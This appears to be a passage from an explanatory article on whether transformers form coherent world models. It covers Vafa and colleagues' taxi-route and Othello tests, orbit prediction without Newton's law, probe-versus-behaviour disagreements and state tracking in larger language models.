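The turn the network rates most likely is always legal, so the network passes the usual test. Comparing single turns after the two routes to C also reveals no error. But the network allows "south, then east" after only one of the routes, so it fails to treat them as leading to the same place. Vafa and colleagues call this a compression error. A probe could still correctly read B from the network's activity in both of the last two rows.

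A distinction error is the opposite mistake. "East" leads to B and "north-east" leads to C, and "west" should be possible only after "east". If the network allows "west" after both, it has failed to distinguish the corners. The network is scored on recall (how many of the real differences it finds) and precision (how many of the differences it shows are real).

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to transformers trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. One transformer learned from the shortest routes between points taken from real taxi rides, another from the shortest routes when travel times varied, as they might with traffic, and a third from random routes.

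They also tested detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a route to the destination.

| Test | Shortest routes | Varied costs | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear probe finds the intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same state, same continuations | 10% | 5% | 50% |
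| Distinction precision | 35% | 37% | 99% |
| Distinction recall | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The legal-turn figures are rounded, and no network was perfect. The first network also found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time, so a passenger on an ordinary ride might reasonably think it had a map.

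The researchers built a map from each network's routes to show what it had learned, adding a false street only when a route required one. The map for the network trained on random routes included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To check whether occasional slips could explain these false streets, the researchers built another map from correct routes that they had corrupted at the same error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the network's errors were more than occasional slips.

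A network can score low on treating equal states alike even if it makes few errors. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one history, and the network failed if it rejected any of them after the other history. If each continuation independently had a 97.7 per cent chance of passing, all 30 would pass only about half the time (0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.5). The third network could therefore have a fairly good model of the streets despite its score of 50 per cent, and its results with detours suggest that it does. For the first two networks, the collapse in performance under detours is better evidence of an incoherent model than their low scores are.

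A network trained only on the shortest routes has never had to recover from a wrong turn, which probably explains much of the collapse. But a network with a usable map wouldn't need examples of recovery, because it could plan a new route from wherever it was.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) gives a stronger reply, finding that the test for equal states produces rides that have already taken many turns and still have far to go, a combination that was rare in training. On these rides, the signals that update the network's record of its position become weaker, and noise adds to the errors. When the researchers strengthened the record by adding the direction for the true intersection after each turn, the network recovered from these failures. So at least one network seems to keep and use a record of its position but doesn't always update it correctly, which is a different fault from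 having no map.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games treated identical positions alike in 98 per cent of tests, and 97 per cent of its games remained legal when random moves replaced one in ten of its own. The version trained on tournament games scored 0 and 5 per cent on the same two measures. For the random-game version, probes, edits and behaviour all suggest that the model represents a coherent board. They could easily have disagreed, so their agreement is good evidence of a world model, at least for that game.

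### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

They trained a transformer on simulated positions from 10 million solar systems. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in the planets' positions. This is possible without any concept of force. For a planet on a circular orbit that moves through an angle θ at each step, each coordinate, measured from the centre, follows the rule

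next = 2cos θ × current − previous

If θ is 60 degrees, 2cos θ is 1, so a coordinate that starts at 1 and 0.5 continues −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1. The rule predicts the orbit perfectly without using mass or gravity.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, or trained it further, to output the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it 1 per cent of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems. For each of five samples of new systems, a program then searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance.

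| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The other two formulas were equally strange. When a comparison model received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, the same procedure recovered Newton's law from every sample.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas alone are weak evidence for that, because a search for a formula that fits poor predictions will probably return something strange and different each time. The comparison model also had an advantage. A light planet and a heavy one can follow almost the same path around a star, so a planet's mass is hard to infer from its positions, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. Acceleration would have been a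 fairer target than force. Still, three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions.

The firmer conclusion is that learning to predict orbits did not prepare the network to learn forces from a few examples. It isn't clear why. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks for an explanation in inductive biases, a network's tendencies to prefer some solutions over others when several fit the data. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

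### How sound tests can disagree

Most probes measure what information someone can read from a network's activity on inputs like those in training. A behavioural test measures what the network does with its information, often on less familiar inputs. Both results can be correct, and they conflict only if we add an assumption that connects them.

In the taxi study, a network that represents its position correctly on ordinary rides won't necessarily do so on every ride. The probe's mistakes also don't show that the network itself has the wrong position. The probe gave the wrong intersection for the shortest-route network 9 per cent of the time. If the network had been wrong each time, and the errors were independent, it would have completed only about 2 per cent of 40-turn routes without an error. Yet 99 per cent of its routes were valid. Either the network can choose a legal turn without representing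 the exact intersection, or it represents the intersection in a way that a linear probe sometimes misses.

Behavioural tests also rely on assumptions, because a language model may fail on unfamiliar input even if it has a world model. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) combines linear probes with a test of which actions a language model accepts as valid. The paper notes that its models learned only from valid plans, whereas the test includes invalid actions.

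Another mismatch concerns what a network uses when it learns a new task. The 2025 study also took networks trained on Othello and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. The researchers found that, on new tasks, networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same moves. Nanda and colleagues could read almost every square of Othello-GPT's board, though they trained their probes on up to 3.5 million games. A network may contain the whole board while relying mainly on the parts that determine the next move, so information that a probe can find won't necessarily guide further learning.

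Sometimes a probe succeeds where the model's behaviour fails completely. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to judge validity by answering yes or no. It answered yes to all 1,200 questions, and half of those answers were wrong. But a probe of the model's internal activity scored 0.964 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even on kinds of question left out of the probe's training. The vocabulary of the questions gave away part of the answer, but a baseline that used only vocabulary scored 0.76. It is therefore wrong to assume that a model's answers reflect all the information it has.

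### Larger language models

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also gave language models logic puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues allowed only one seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it accepted exactly the same further clues after both sets in only 21 per cent of cases. In this test, as in the taxi test, a single inconsistent judgement counts as a failure.

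Newer models still lose track of longer histories. *Grid-Bench* (2026) describes a small world and a series of events, then requires the model to give the complete final state. GPT-5.6 Sol was exactly right 95 per cent of the time after one event and 13 per cent after 64. If each event had carried an independent 5 per cent chance of a permanent error, about 4 per cent of its answers would have been right after 64, so its errors accumulate more slowly than the one-event result suggests.

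Every model also sometimes gave the wrong state for an early part of a history but, in a separate query, the correct state for a longer part of the same history. A wrong answer therefore doesn't always mean that the model has lost the information it needs to get later states right. It may rebuild the state from the text for each query instead of keeping a running record. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) proposes a way to test this with probes, using objects that move between boxes. If a probe can read the location of every object before the model receives a question, the model is probably keeping a running record. If a probe can read only the contents of the box in the question, the model probably gathers the relevant information when it needs it, and could answer correctly without ever having a complete internal model of the boxes.
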